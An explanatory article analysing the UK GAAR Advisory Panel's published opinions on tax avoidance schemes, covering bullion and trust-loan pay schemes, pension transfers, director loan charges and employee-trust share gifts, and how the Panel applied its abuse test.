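The scheme used gold because of Part 7A of the Income Tax (Earnings and Pensions) Act 2003, which Parliament added in 2011 to stop employers from disguising pay by routing it through trusts and other third parties. If a trust lends money to an employee as a reward, the employee pays income tax on the whole loan, even though it has to be repaid. But when an employee receives an asset and gives something in return, one provision can reduce the taxable amount, possibly to zero. The company argued that this provision applied. It also claimed an immediate corporation tax deduction, although a company normally can't claim one until the employee pays tax on the reward.

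The sub-panel took the questions in section 207 one by one. On whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, it found that employers don't normally pay people in gold, and that anyone who could have used cash had no reason except tax to buy gold and sell it at once. It considered it normal to set up an employee benefit trust, but abnormal to have the employees take over the company's obligation to fund it.

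The sub-panel considered the policy of the law by asking what ordinary transaction would have had the same commercial result. It concluded that the company would have put money into the trust and the trust would have lent it to the directors, who would then have paid tax under Part 7A. A tax-free result therefore contradicted the policy.

This comparison also meant that the sub-panel didn't have to decide whether the directors had made their promise to the trust on commercial terms, or whether they would ever keep it. HMRC doubted both, but a trust loan is taxable even if the borrower intends to repay it.

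The question about shortcomings in the law was harder. Part 7A has two similar reliefs. One expressly excludes arrangements connected with tax avoidance, but the company had used the other, which does not. A lawyer could argue that Parliament left the condition out deliberately. The sub-panel had no published explanation for the difference and saw no obvious reason for it. It thought it "inconceivable" that Parliament had expected the relief to reduce the directors' tax to nothing, so it treated the missing condition as a shortcoming and the scheme as an attempt to exploit it.

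The other statutory signs made little difference. Part 7A is designed to tax people on more than their economic gain, so a gap between taxable and economic income doesn't prove much. Both sides also agreed that no established practice was relevant. All three members concluded that the scheme was not a reasonable course of action.

### What the guidance had already settled

One of HMRC's worked examples, D24, already covered part of this. It describes employers who reward staff by buying and selling platinum sponge, a form of the metal. The sub-panel quoted its conclusion that there was "little doubt" that the scheme involved contrived or abnormal steps. According to Tax Journal, employers had once commonly used gold and platinum to avoid National Insurance contributions, and in December 2004 a Treasury minister threatened retrospective laws against future schemes.

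So anyone who read D24 in 2014 should have known that HMRC would see the gold as contrived. The sub-panel cited no example for the directors' promise to fund the trust, and worked out for itself why that was abnormal. On shortcomings, it relied on HMRC's general remark, in the introduction to the examples, that the GAAR is meant to stop "contrived ways of circumventing the disguised remuneration rules". That remark covers the bullion scheme well, but only once the reader has decided that the scheme is contrived, which D24 helped to establish. The two passages together left very little doubt, though neither would have been enough alone.

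Example D25A, in which a company uses contrived steps to avoid Part 7A, is closer, but it came four months too late for Mr X and Mrs Y.

### Two more gold cases

In November 2017 the Panel issued opinions on two more companies that had used gold in almost the same way.

| Date of opinion | Reward | When the steps took place | Edition of the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2017 | About £300,000 for two directors | September 2014 | April 2013 |
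| 9 November 2017 | About £5m for a sole director | September 2015 | January 2015 |
| 10 November 2017 | About £120,000 for one of two directors | February 2014 | April 2013 |

Both November sub-panels said they had reached the same conclusion as in July for similar reasons, and much of their text repeats the first opinion almost word for word. In the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice originally issued on 9 November 2017* (2017), the sub-panel could also use the new example, D25A, because this director's scheme came after it. The sub-panel found that he had tried to get round Part 7A in the same way as the company in the example.

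The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice originally issued on 10 November 2017* (2017) covered steps taken before D25A existed. The steps also predated the extension of the GAAR to National Insurance, so the sub-panel considered only income tax and corporation tax, but it reached the same verdict. In these cases, at least, the new example gave the Panel another reason for a conclusion it would have reached anyway.

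### One opinion for many taxpayers

HMRC doesn't have to refer every user of a scheme to the Panel. HMRC explains that since September 2016 it has been able to extend one opinion to "equivalent" arrangements in two ways. Before it makes a final decision on a lead case, it can send a pooling notice to other users, who then wait for the Panel's opinion on a case from the pool. Once it has decided to cancel the tax advantage in one case, it can send a notice of binding to users it hasn't yet dealt with and apply the existing opinion to them.

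Arrangements are equivalent if their results, the means of achieving them, and the features that make them arguably abusive are all substantially the same. Anyone who gets a notice can still settle. After seeing the opinion, they have 30 days to argue that they gained no tax advantage or that their arrangements are materially different. At this stage they can't simply argue that the Panel got the lead case wrong. A change in the amount or the metal is unlikely to count as a material difference.

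If the lead taxpayer settles early, HMRC can choose another case from the pool, or ask the Panel about the scheme in general without naming a lead taxpayer. Other users of the scheme can volunteer their own cases. Each opinion can affect far more people than the few it describes. According to Tax Adviser, HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying Panel opinions by the time of its 2020/21 annual report.

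### Loans through trusts

The next group of schemes did not use gold. The *GAAR Panel opinion of 25 June 2018* (2018) was the GAAR Advisory Panel's third that year on much the same plan. In late 2013 a company lent about £791,000 to its owner and two employees, nearly all of it to the owner. Separately, it promised to pay the same amount to a trustee, then transferred the benefit of that promise to a retirement trust for its staff. Finally, everyone signed deeds that cancelled the loans and the company's promise, and left the three borrowers owing the same amounts to the retirement trust.

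Like the bullion directors, they ended up with cash from the company and a debt to a trust. A direct loan from the trust would have been taxable under Part 7A, but the company argued that Part 7A didn't apply because the employer had handed over the money. The sub-panel treated the result as a trust loan in substance and the deeds as contrived.

The sub-panel also answered a better objection, that Part 7A can be harsh because an employee who repays a trust loan the next day gets none of the tax back. HMRC's guidance generally protects people who step round a "bear trap" of this kind, but the sub-panel said the protection covers only inappropriate charges, and that a charge Parliament intended can't be inappropriate in this sense. This was the most useful addition to the bullion opinions, because it limits a defence that could otherwise apply to almost any scheme for avoiding Part 7A.

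The February 2018 opinion on a similar scheme dealt with timing, as the company had set up its retirement trust shortly before the GAAR took effect in July 2013. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel opinion* (2018), the Panel held that the later steps could be abusive on their own, and that the earlier ones were preparatory or could be ignored.

In October 2018 the Panel gave opinions on a contractor and an employee who received most of their pay as loans. Ross Martin's *GAAR panel opinion*, a summary on a tax information site, reports that they kept a much higher share of their gross income than they normally would have. Later sub-panels have quoted one of these opinions for its short statement that people should pay tax on the money available to them from their work.

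Tax Adviser quotes an opinion published in July 2021 on another trust loan scheme, in which the sub-panel wrote that it "should come as no surprise" that its conclusion was similar to those in earlier cases.

### Pensions that directors sold to each other

A pension scheme that reached the Panel in February 2022 was more unusual, and two later versions show more clearly what the Panel will and will not accept. In the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 07 August 2024* (2024), a company set aside about £180,000 to reward its 45-year-old sole director, R. It then promised him a pension of £14,526 a year from the age of 70. Four months later it paid £185,000 to S, its company secretary, who owned the other half of its shares, and S took over the promise. The company claimed a deduction for the £180,000, and nobody paid income tax or National Insurance. According to HMRC, advice on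 the arrangements cost about £29,000.

The sub-panel accepted the first two stages, because companies may reward directors and may do it with pensions, although a small company seldom offers one like this. It objected only to the third stage. Pension schemes sometimes pay an insurance company to take over their obligations, but S was a private individual with no apparent pension experience. She might go bankrupt, spend the money or die before R. An accountant was to check from time to time that she had enough assets, but the sub-panel didn't think this made up for the difference between her and an insurance company.

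If the company had paid an insurer instead of S, the sub-panel would have had much less reason to call the transfer abnormal, though its opinion doesn't settle whether the tax result would then have been acceptable.

The company pointed out that the director in the 2022 case had benefited at once, through a credit to his own loan account, while R had received no cash at all. The sub-panel said it had considered the case afresh, without relying on the earlier opinion, but it thought the two verdicts were consistent because both companies had transferred a pension obligation to an individual with no experience of pensions. Its opinion extended the Panel's reasoning beyond the gold and loan schemes, in which the people rewarded had money to spend immediately.

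The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 29 October 2024* (2024) concerns two directors who each took on the obligation to pay the other's pension. Both were 61 and planned to retire at 75. One was entitled to £8,314 a year and the other to £7,287. The company paid them a total of £142,000 for taking on the obligations. A sub-panel with different members found the arrangement abnormal for similar reasons, and added that the two pensions would largely cancel out. It saw no point in receiving a pension "if most or all of it is to be paid away".

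### Two payments on the same day

The latest scheme is simpler and affects people with much less power over how they are paid. The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 29 July 2026* (2026) concerned an umbrella company, a firm that employs temporary workers and supplies them to clients, often through recruitment agencies. Its workers included nurses, radiographers and social workers. It paid them roughly the minimum wage and deducted tax as usual. Another company paid them a second and generally larger sum, usually on the same day, and deducted nothing.

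One worker's services brought in £55,184 between April 2019 and January 2020. The worker received £10,320 in taxed salary and £34,015 in untaxed payments, about 80% of the total. Fees came to £8,881, and the income tax deducted was £358.

HMRC had referred a business that supplied workers to the scheme and made the untaxed payments. It did so under a 2017 law that penalises people who enable abusive tax avoidance and uses the same test of abuse as the GAAR. The business sent no representations, and the sub-panel never saw full details of what the second payments were supposed to be. The sub-panel decided it didn't need them, because the payments corresponded to the work and splitting pay in this way was contrived.

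This opinion was new mainly in the kind of defendant it covered, rather than in its reasoning about abuse. It also continued a change in how the Panel handles shortcomings in the law. In 2017 the sub-panel identified a specific missing condition. In August 2024 the sub-panel found no clear loophole, but reasoned that if the scheme worked, the law must have a shortcoming. In 2026 the sub-panel assumed that the scheme's users were trying to exploit a perceived shortcoming. On the 2024 reasoning, almost any successful avoidance scheme would meet the shortcomings part of the test, so the verdict depends mostly on the parts about policy and contrivance.

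### A one-sided record

The Panel sided with HMRC in every case described above. Drysdale found that the first twelve opinions, up to May 2019, were all unanimous and against the taxpayer. Tax Adviser's review of the first 19 mentions no win for a taxpayer. HMRC has since published at least five more. Three are the opinions from 2024 and July 2026 on pensions and dual payments. The other two, HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) and an opinion from February 2025, deal with gifts of shares to employee trusts.

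That makes at least 24 published cases, and counting individual notices would give a higher total. The bullion case produced three notices, one each for the company and its two directors, and so did the February 2025 case, according to Ross Martin's *GAAR opinion*. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) lists three documents.

The Panel's record is weaker evidence of its leanings than it seems, because HMRC chooses the cases. After the first opinion, Tax Journal predicted that HMRC would try to build up a run of wins by referring mass-marketed schemes from small specialist firms, rather than risk defeat over a large company's transaction. HMRC can also drop a case if the taxpayer's reply is convincing. Settlements have the opposite effect, since taxpayers with hopeless cases have good reason to give up before the Panel sees them. But the repeated referrals of very similar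 schemes suggest that HMRC's choice matters more. Twenty opinions on clear abuse can make its treatment very predictable, but they don't show where acceptable planning begins.

No tribunal appears to have ruled yet on whether a scheme fails the double reasonableness test. HMRC expects to argue the GAAR alongside its other objections to a scheme, and a tribunal that accepts one of those need not consider the GAAR. In *AD Bly Groundworks*, which the August 2024 sub-panel discussed, companies had claimed deductions for pensions they had promised but not funded. The Upper Tribunal refused the deductions in 2024 under the ordinary tax rule that an expense must be incurred wholly and exclusively for the trade. It is therefore unknown how often a court would excuse something that the Panel finds unreasonable.

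### Complaints about the procedure

Early critics expected the Panel to be too lenient. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) argued that tax professionals probably tolerate avoidance more than the public does, and that HMRC would be very unlikely to pursue a case if even one member found the conduct reasonable. The Panel's unanimous opinions since then are only weak evidence against this, because even a lenient panel would probably have rejected the gold scheme.

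Others worried about taxpayers. In 2017 a lawyer quoted by Out-Law wondered whether the Panel could be "a shield for taxpayers, as well as a sword for HMRC". It gives taxpayers limited protection at best, because they can't start the process and HMRC may carry on even if the Panel finds the planning reasonable.

Tax Journal asked whether the Panel needed to look at the gold scheme at all, when the courts would almost certainly have struck it down, and answered that the Panel was faster. Almost all the avoidance cases that HMRC had recently listed as decided were about transactions more than ten years old, while the Panel gave its opinion on the gold within three years. That advantage has since shrunk. The August 2024 opinion came more than seven years after the company paid S, and the October one more than six years after the directors swapped pensions. The taxpayer has fixed deadlines at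 each stage, but the law sets none for HMRC or the sub-panel. Drysdale reports, however, that an opinion normally takes no more than 60 days once the members have all the material.

Tax Adviser complained that advisers learn little from repeated opinions on the same kind of scheme. It wanted opinions on a wider range of cases, such as people trying to leave film investment schemes. The Panel had considered one case involving film-related losses, published in February 2019, but the general point is fair. Tax Adviser also defended the repetition, saying that promoters might sell such schemes to millions of moderately paid health workers and teachers, and that an opinion gives HMRC a reliable way to act against them. The 2026 case, which involved nurses and social workers, makes that defence more convincing.

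The companies in the two 2024 pension cases both complained that HMRC's referrals relied on what it knew about other taxpayers' arrangements. The August sub-panel replied that HMRC may use its experience if it explains its view of the case at hand, which it had done. The October sub-panel said that it had no power to rule on such complaints. It said it would normally point out an obvious error, but saw none.

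Both companies also said that HMRC had wrongly combined separate decisions into one scheme. In August the sub-panel avoided the problem by finding the transfer to S unreasonable on its own. In October the sub-panel treated reviewing HMRC's description of the arrangements as outside its remit. The August approach is better for the taxpayer, because under the October approach HMRC could influence the result by choosing where a scheme starts and ends, and the taxpayer would have to go to a tribunal to challenge that choice.

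## Loans from a family company

The Panel first sided with a taxpayer in an opinion dated 26 April 2022, after agreeing with HMRC in every earlier published case. The case concerned a tax charge on loans that owners take from their own companies. The Panel has considered several other schemes for avoiding this charge, so readers can compare the one that passed with the ones that failed.

### The charge and its purpose

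An owner who wants a company's profits can take a dividend or a salary and pay tax on it. Or the company can lend the owner the money and never ask for it back. Parliament has taxed such loans since it introduced corporation tax in 1965, according to the GAAR Advisory Panel (2020). The current rule, section 455 of the Corporation Tax Act 2010, applies to "close" companies, which Tax Journal describes as broadly those controlled by five or fewer owners or owned entirely by directors.

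The company, not the owner, pays the charge. HMRC's *Close company shareholders* (2024) gives the rate as 33.75% of whatever the owner still owes nine months after the end of the accounting period in which the company made the loan. Ross Martin notes that the rates have since gone up. If a company with a December year end lent its owner £100,000 in 2024, and the owner still owed all of it at the end of September 2025, the company had to pay £33,750. It can reclaim the tax if the owner repays the loan later, so the charge works rather like a deposit held in case the money turns out to be a dividend.

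The obvious way around the deadline is to repay the loan just before it and borrow the money again just after, which tax advisers call "bed and breakfasting". Parliament blocked this in 2013 with two rules. The first applies if the owner repays £5,000 or more and, within 30 days but in a later accounting period, borrows at least that much again. The repayment then counts towards the new loan, and the old one stays outstanding. The second rule covers debts of £15,000 or more and has no 30-day limit, but it applies only if the owner had already arranged to borrow again when making the repayment. Both rules apply only if the new loan comes from the company that was repaid.

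Whiscombe (2022), a tax consultant, wants Parliament to repeal the charge. *Reasonable to avoid s 455, but is it an unreasonable charge?* points out that a company can buy a £1m house and let its owner live there free without paying the charge, but has to pay £337,500 if it lends the owner £1m to buy the same house. The owner pays tax on the benefit in either case. Whiscombe's view has no direct bearing on the GAAR, which takes the policy of the law as given, but it helps to explain why some advisers had little sympathy for HMRC in the 2022 case.

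### A new loan to repay the old one

M was a director and the majority shareholder of Z, the parent company of a group. He owed Z almost £10m when its accounting year ended on 31 May 2016, and nearly £11m by the following February. Z would have to pay the charge unless he repaid by 28 February 2017. That month Y, a subsidiary of Z, lent M money at a commercial rate of interest, and he used it to repay Z in full by 24 February. Ross Martin reports that M then owed Y more than £19m.

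M's advisers admitted that he had taken the second loan to avoid the charge. But according to BKL's *Participator loans* (2022), an accountancy firm's commentary, they argued that borrowing from Y to repay Z was no different from borrowing from a bank, which nobody would have objected to. The comparison isn't quite fair, because after a bank loan the group would have had its money back, whereas M still had the use of it and had only changed which company he owed.

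The Panel agreed with HMRC on two of the three main questions in section 207. It found that the arrangements "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the charge (quoted in Pinsent Masons, 2022), and that they were meant to exploit a shortcoming in the 2013 rules, which didn't cover loans from other companies in a group.

It sided with M on whether the steps were contrived or abnormal. Y had substantial assets of its own and charged interest, so it was reasonable for Y to lend to its ultimate majority shareholder. Using one loan to repay another is also normal. Whiscombe infers that the answer might have been different if Y had needed to borrow the money first.

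The Panel also counted the tax position after the switch in M's favour. His debt to Y could trigger the same charge if he didn't repay it in time, so one possible charge had replaced another. Tax Journal quotes the Panel's view that no value had been extracted in a way that escaped income tax. This part of the reasoning is weaker, since any loan leaves the owner with a debt instead of a dividend, and Parliament created the charge because owners can leave such debts unpaid for years.

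The two sides disagreed about why the 2013 rules left out groups. HMRC said Parliament hadn't had this kind of arrangement in mind and would probably have dealt with it if it had. The taxpayer replied that Parliament would hardly write rules about company taxation without thinking about groups. The Panel more or less agreed with the taxpayer. It called the omission "a big and obvious matter" and didn't think the GAAR could be used to fill a gap of that size.

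This finding is hard to reconcile with the one about policy. If Parliament left groups out on purpose, M's loan didn't defeat its policy. If it left them out by mistake, the size of the mistake doesn't make exploiting it more reasonable. The Panel may have meant that it couldn't tell which, and that when in doubt it shouldn't write a rule for groups itself. That would be sensible, and it fits a clause that gives taxpayers the benefit of the doubt.

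### The year that HMRC left out

M's debt to Y had reached £24m by 31 May 2017, and a new deadline fell in February 2018. The finance team discussed "cycling" the loan in emails. Y lent money to Z, Z lent it to M, and M used it to repay Y, so again no company paid the charge.

HMRC's formal notice covered only the events up to February 2017. The Panel therefore did not consider the second round, and it saw no evidence that anyone had planned the two rounds together. It said its conclusions might have been different if it had considered the wider arrangements. Whiscombe finds it a mystery that HMRC challenged the first round instead of the second, which looked much easier to attack.

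Each step in the second round was an ordinary loan, as in the first. Only the circle looks contrived, and a reader can see it only by considering the three loans together. HMRC chooses where the description of a scheme begins and ends, and it seems to have chosen badly here.

### Four schemes that failed

In the scheme the GAAR Advisory Panel (2017) considered that November, Mr A owed £460,000 to a company of which he was the sole director and shareholder. A promoter sold him a plan using an offshore trust. Mr A bought an interest in the trust for about £500,000, and the trust lent him almost exactly that sum, so his only expense was £500 in set-up costs. He then sold his company the right to the trust's income until the year 2135. The company credited him with £500,000, which cleared his debt.

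The trust's only asset was meant to be its loan to Mr A, so the family company had paid £500,000 for income that he would have to provide. The trustee, a company linked to the promoter, could also end the family company's right to this income at any time by giving the trust's assets to Mr A's family trust. The sub-panel thought the normal way to get the same result would have been a £500,000 dividend. It found the steps contrived but saw no shortcoming in the law, which already had separate rules for dividends, loans and other benefits to owners.

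The opinion of April 2019 concerned two shareholders who took £250,000 out of their company through bets on the exchange rate. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2019) describes the steps for the smaller shareholder, also called Mr A:

1. The two shareholders and the company jointly bought a second-hand investment bond. The company provided almost all of the price.
2. Mr A sold an option for £85,000. There was a 5% chance that the exchange rate would move far enough for him to have to hand over £1.7m in government bonds.
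3. He transferred the option to the investment bond, with a "cooling off" right to take it back. The bond's manager took out a matching option to cover the risk.
4. The option expired harmlessly eight days later. Mr A took it back and was entitled to the £85,000, while the investment bond bore the cost of the matching option and became almost worthless.

The other shareholder did the same for £165,000, and the company lost £273,000 including fees. Mr A argued that the £85,000 was tax-free because the law exempts profits on options over government bonds. He would never have sold the option on its own, the sub-panel replied, so the sub-panel had to judge the package as a whole. It treated the £85,000 as a disguised dividend and mentioned the charge on loans only as a fallback, in case the company couldn't lawfully have paid a dividend. As in 2017, it found contrived steps but no specific shortcoming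 in the law.

The sub-panel also drew on HMRC's worked example D14, in which a scheme to create a tax loss depends on an exchange rate condition with an 85% chance of being met. HMRC disregards the condition because everyone involved expected the scheme to succeed. The sub-panel reasoned that the same applied more strongly at 95%. A figure in an example can therefore help settle later cases where the chance of success is higher, but D14 doesn't help with a condition that has a 50% chance of failing. Tax Journal reports that another scheme of this design, with a £250,000 premium, also failed.

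The scheme in the December 2020 opinion is the closest to M's. A property dealer's main shareholder owed the company about £1.6m at the end of 2014. Two weeks before the deadline of 30 September 2015, his advisers proposed a plan. He set up a new company in Guernsey, which issued shares worth almost £2m without requiring payment, and he promised to pay if it ever did. The advisers valued the new company at £2m because of this promise. He then gave it to the property company to settle his debt, which had grown to about £1.8m.

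The sub-panel had no objection to repaying a loan just before the deadline, or to repaying it with an asset instead of cash. It also didn't think that involving another company was necessarily contrived. But the one used here had no apparent purpose except to hold the owner's promise, and the property company was still owed the money, now through an inactive subsidiary. The sub-panel reasoned that if the scheme worked, the law must have a shortcoming. After HMRC referred the case, the owner's advisers conceded that the tax was due, but the law still required the sub-panel to finish its opinion.

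The last of the four opinions came in June 2022, two months after M's. According to Ross Martin, a company set up a trust to which it owed £950,000. The trust's beneficiary was a partnership in which the company had a 99.5% share, so the company effectively owed the money to itself. Its director then took over the debt to the trust, and in return the company credited £950,000 to his loan account. The Panel found contrived steps and a shortcoming, because the taxpayers believed the rules on loans to owners didn't cover debts created and transferred in this way.

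### Contrived steps and gaps in the law

In all five cases the Panel found that the result went against the policy of the law. It differed on the other questions:

| Opinion | Result for the owner | Contrived steps? | Shortcoming in the law? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | £460,000 debt cleared, new debt to a trust | Yes | No | No |
| April 2019 | £250,000 credited to two owners, no new debt | Yes | No specific one | No |
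| December 2020 | £1.8m debt cleared, promise to pay a shell company | Yes | Yes, if the scheme worked | No |
| April 2022 | Nearly £11m debt cleared, new loan from a subsidiary | No | Yes | Yes |
| June 2022 | £950,000 credited, new debt to a trust | Yes | Yes | No |

The Panel found contrived steps in every case that taxpayers lost and none in the one that a taxpayer won. Its findings on shortcomings didn't match the verdicts, since it found one in the case the taxpayer won and none in two that taxpayers lost.

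The five opinions fit the rule that arrangements are unreasonable if they both defeat the policy of the law and use contrived steps to do it. Contrivance alone can't explain the opinions, because HMRC accepts contrived steps in two of its worked examples, the delayed land sale and the loan notes with a currency option.

They fit another explanation equally well. Only M's scheme left the owner with a debt that could trigger the same charge again. The December 2020 owner also ended up owing money within the group, but on unpaid shares, which his advisers hoped would fall outside the charge. So the two most similar cases differ in two ways, which was also the problem with HMRC's offshore trust examples, D20 and D21. To separate the two explanations, the Panel would need a case in which an owner repays a loan by ordinary steps but ends up with a debt that can never trigger the charge, and none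 of the five is like that. With only one acceptable case, it would be rash to treat the absence of contrived steps as a safe harbour.

### Who should close the gap

Critics of the April 2022 opinion can point out that it left a known gap open and even publicised it. The minister who commissioned the GAAR study had hoped a GAAR would spare Parliament from closing such gaps, and M's loan looked like a good opportunity to use it that way, because the Panel had identified both the policy and the gap in it. The December 2020 sub-panel had also criticised an owner for failing to "keep off the grass" around these same 2013 rules.

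Many advisers thought closing the gap was Parliament's job. Ian Robotham of Pinsent Masons said HMRC had found the limits of the GAAR's power, and that some shortcomings are so substantial that only legislation can deal with them. The law firm Proskauer's newsletter, *UK Tax Round Up* (2022), welcomed the opinion as a sign that HMRC can't use the GAAR against every transaction it wishes the law had covered, and expressed some surprise that HMRC had tried to use it here.

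Whiscombe identifies a practical difficulty that supports them. HMRC didn't state in its notice how much tax it wanted or who should pay it. If HMRC had treated M's debt to Z as still outstanding, Z would have owed the charge. But Y had really lent M the money and could also owe the charge, so the group might have paid twice on what was in substance one debt. Z might also never have been able to reclaim its tax, because repayment of the loan normally triggers the refund, and the loan had already been repaid. Legislation can deal with such consequences in advance, whereas a general clause leaves HMRC to work them out case by case.

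BKL predicted in August 2022 that the government would soon legislate, but it didn't do so until 30 October 2024. HMRC's paper on the change describes groups in which companies make new loans and owners repay old ones in a chain, so that the owners take out more and more without any charge. HMRC concedes in the paper that the existing rules "cannot catch the behaviour". The official estimate of the extra revenue is only £5m to £10m a year, so the delay probably cost the government little.

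The *Finance Act 2025* (2025) moves the bed-and-breakfasting rules to another chapter but still applies them one company at a time. Instead of extending them to groups, Parliament strengthened a broader rule, which taxes benefits that owners get from close companies through tax avoidance arrangements. Previously a company could escape that charge if the owner repaid the money, but section 81 removes this relief for payments from 30 October 2024. M's advisers had admitted that the second loan was meant to avoid a tax charge, so someone who copied M today would probably have to pay.

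Parliament therefore closed the gap partly with another general clause, which has the usual disadvantage that its reach is uncertain. Tax Journal warned that it could catch companies' ordinary commercial arrangements by accident, because it can be hard to say whether avoiding tax was a main purpose.

### The value of one acceptable case

Stein (2022), in *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour*, counts twenty published decisions for HMRC before this one. Anyone could have predicted all twenty by answering "unreasonable" without reading the facts. Because they all went the same way, those decisions couldn't show which of their shared features mattered. M's case shows that the Panel doesn't reject every arrangement that defeats the policy of a tax rule, exploits a gap, or is sent to it by HMRC, though readers could have drawn any of those conclusions from the earlier decisions.

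M's case is also useful to advisers because HMRC attacked the loan and three independent experts decided against HMRC. HMRC's acceptable worked examples can't show such a result, because HMRC chose them itself and they cover planning it never meant to attack. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022* (2022) accordingly offers the opinion to readers as a guide to when arrangements "may not be abusive".

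The "may" is appropriate because the verdict depended on the interest M paid, Y's own assets and the lack of any plan for a second round of loans. Like some of HMRC's worked examples, the opinion is now partly out of date. It's still true that defeating a policy through a gap in the law isn't always abusive, but since the law changed in 2024, this specific transaction is no longer safe to copy. HMRC's page, last updated in July 2022, doesn't mention the change.

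## Gifts of shares to employee trusts

HMRC's worked example D29 describes a way of avoiding inheritance tax by giving shares to a trust for a company's employees. Four of the Panel's opinions deal with variants of the same scheme, so readers can check how well one example guides decisions when the facts change.

### The exemption and the family

UK inheritance tax takes 40% of an estate's value above a tax-free threshold. Putting property into a trust shortly before death doesn't usually avoid the tax, because it also applies to such gifts if the donor dies within seven years. However, the *Inheritance Tax Act 1984, Section 28* (1984) exempts a gift of company shares to a suitable trust for the company's employees, even if the donor dies the next day. The trust also doesn't pay the charge that most trusts pay every ten years.

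The company must carry on a "trade, profession or undertaking". According to *IHTM42950*, a page of HMRC's inheritance tax manual, the trustees must hold more than half of the ordinary shares and a majority of the votes. Section 28(4) excludes the company's owners and people connected with them, such as their families, so the trust must not allow its property to be used for their benefit "at any time".

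Section 28(6) narrows this exclusion by disregarding payments that count as the recipient's income for income tax. The trustees may therefore pay the donor's daughter £20,000 a year as taxable income, but they can't give her £700,000 of capital. Lawyers disagree about whether she remains excluded after the donor dies, when her connection with a shareholder arguably ends.

The version of section 28 that applied to all four cases set no minimum number of employees and didn't require any of them to come from outside the family. On its wording, a trust could qualify even if the only people working for the company were the donor's children.

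### Example D29

In D29, which dates from April 2013, S is a widow in poor health who wants to reduce the tax on her estate. She arranges for advisers to form a company and pays about £2m for almost all of its shares. The company doesn't trade and keeps the money on deposit. Its only employees are S and two advisers. The directors set up an employee trust, and S gives it her shares before she dies. On the taxpayer's analysis, her children are no longer connected with a shareholder, so the trustees can pay them the capital with very little tax.

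HMRC calls this abusive. It says the exemption is meant to help a business develop and survive a change of owner by giving its employees benefits and incentives, but here there is "no genuine business that is set to continue and no genuine employees". HMRC considers the whole scheme contrived and identifies two shortcomings in the law: the family connection ends at death, and section 28 sets no minimum number of unrelated employees. It would tax the gift as if S had used an ordinary trust.

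D29 combines a new company, idle cash, a dying donor, no real employees and a way of getting capital to the children. Part D has no similar example of an acceptable arrangement, such as one with a working business and ten staff, so readers have to rely on HMRC's reasons to tell which of these features matter.

### Three variants

The schemes that reached the Panel each lacked at least one feature of D29:

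| Opinion | Time of the gift | Company | People in the company at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | February 2015, two months before death | New, mostly cash and one property | The donor and her son, unpaid directors |
| October 2024 | February 2016, under four months before death | New, a rental property and a similar amount of cash | Three family directors |
| January 2026, E Limited | 2014, days before death | Long established, about three quarters cash | The donor, its only employee, and a son |
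| January 2026, C Limited | 2014, days before death | New, but with an old property business | Two sons, both directors |

The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 2 March 2020* (2020) concerns Mrs A, who put about £750,000 into a new company and gave about 95% of the shares to an employee trust. Her son, as executor, argued that D29 was different because this trust was meant to hold the shares for the long term. The sub-panel accepted this intention but didn't think it helped, because a long-lived trust could keep the family's money out of inheritance tax for generations. It found D29's reasoning "clearly applicable" and said the example depended on the lack of genuine employees and of a substantive business rather than on a quick payout.

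The sub-panel also described a gift that might have been acceptable, which HMRC hadn't done in D29. If Mrs A had owned a long-standing family company with a long-standing workforce, the gift could have had the legitimate aim of encouraging the staff to carry on the business, even if some or all of them were relatives. A gift just before death might also have been acceptable if the business was active and substantial. This is the most useful part of the opinion for a family with a real company, although the sub-panel's view was tentative.

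The GAAR Advisory Panel issued its next opinion on the exemption on 29 October 2024. It concerned Mrs Z, who had used the same advisers, trustee and barrister as Mrs A's family. Her company owned a rental property worth about £900,000, and she gave the trust about 1.4 million £1 shares. The trust deed stated that relatives would no longer be excluded once her death had ended their connection with her, but her executors disputed that this allowed the relatives to take capital.

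The executors again contrasted their long-term trust with D29. They also said that HMRC's delays had held the business back, and argued that HMRC's failure to apply the GAAR to Mrs A's estate suggested that the Panel's reasoning in 2020 was flawed. The sub-panel knew nothing about what HMRC had done and considered it irrelevant. The argument is also weak because HMRC could have had other reasons for stopping, including its technical objections to the exemption.

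This sub-panel asked for any papers explaining what Mrs Z had wanted. HMRC and the advisers had none, and the executors didn't reply. The sub-panel accepted that she might have wished to benefit unknown future employees, but it had no evidence that she did. It found that the steps were abnormal in combination, though each was acceptable alone.

The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 30 January 2026* (2026) concerns E Limited, a property investment company that Mr Z had owned for many years. His representatives said this distinguished it from the company in the 2020 case, which had done no significant business before the gift. They added that the earlier trust deeds left some doubt about whether relatives could take capital tax-free, whereas Mr Z's relatives could receive only taxable income.

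These were real differences, but the sub-panel still found against the family. E Limited had about £760,000 in cash and £250,000 in investments, and the sub-panel thought it was largely the kind of "money box" that a minister had warned about in 1978. It also considered events after Mr Z's death, when three of his grandchildren became employees. In 2016 and 2017 the company paid dividends on family members' two shares and apparently none on the rest, which all belonged to the trust. The dividends are the best evidence in any of the four cases that the trust operated for the family's benefit.

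### C Limited

The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 30 January 2026* (2026) on a second company, C Limited, apparently concerns the same estate, since the trustee, the executors' roles and the dates of HMRC's notices all match. If so, the four opinions cover only three families. The steps were as follows:

1. Mr Z had run a property investment business by himself for many years. In 2014 he informally brought his two sons into a partnership, but kept all the capital profits and 98% of the income.
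2. Days before he died, he gave his sons power of attorney and engaged tax advisers. His sons became the directors of a new company, C Limited.
3. The partnership transferred its business to C Limited in return for about 2.2 million £1 shares, nearly all of which went to Mr Z.
4. One son, acting as his attorney, gave Mr Z's shares to the trustee for nothing. The sons kept 20,000 shares, or about 1%.

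C Limited had no employees, but the trust also covered its officers, so only family members could benefit at that point. The deed restricted them to payments subject to income tax.

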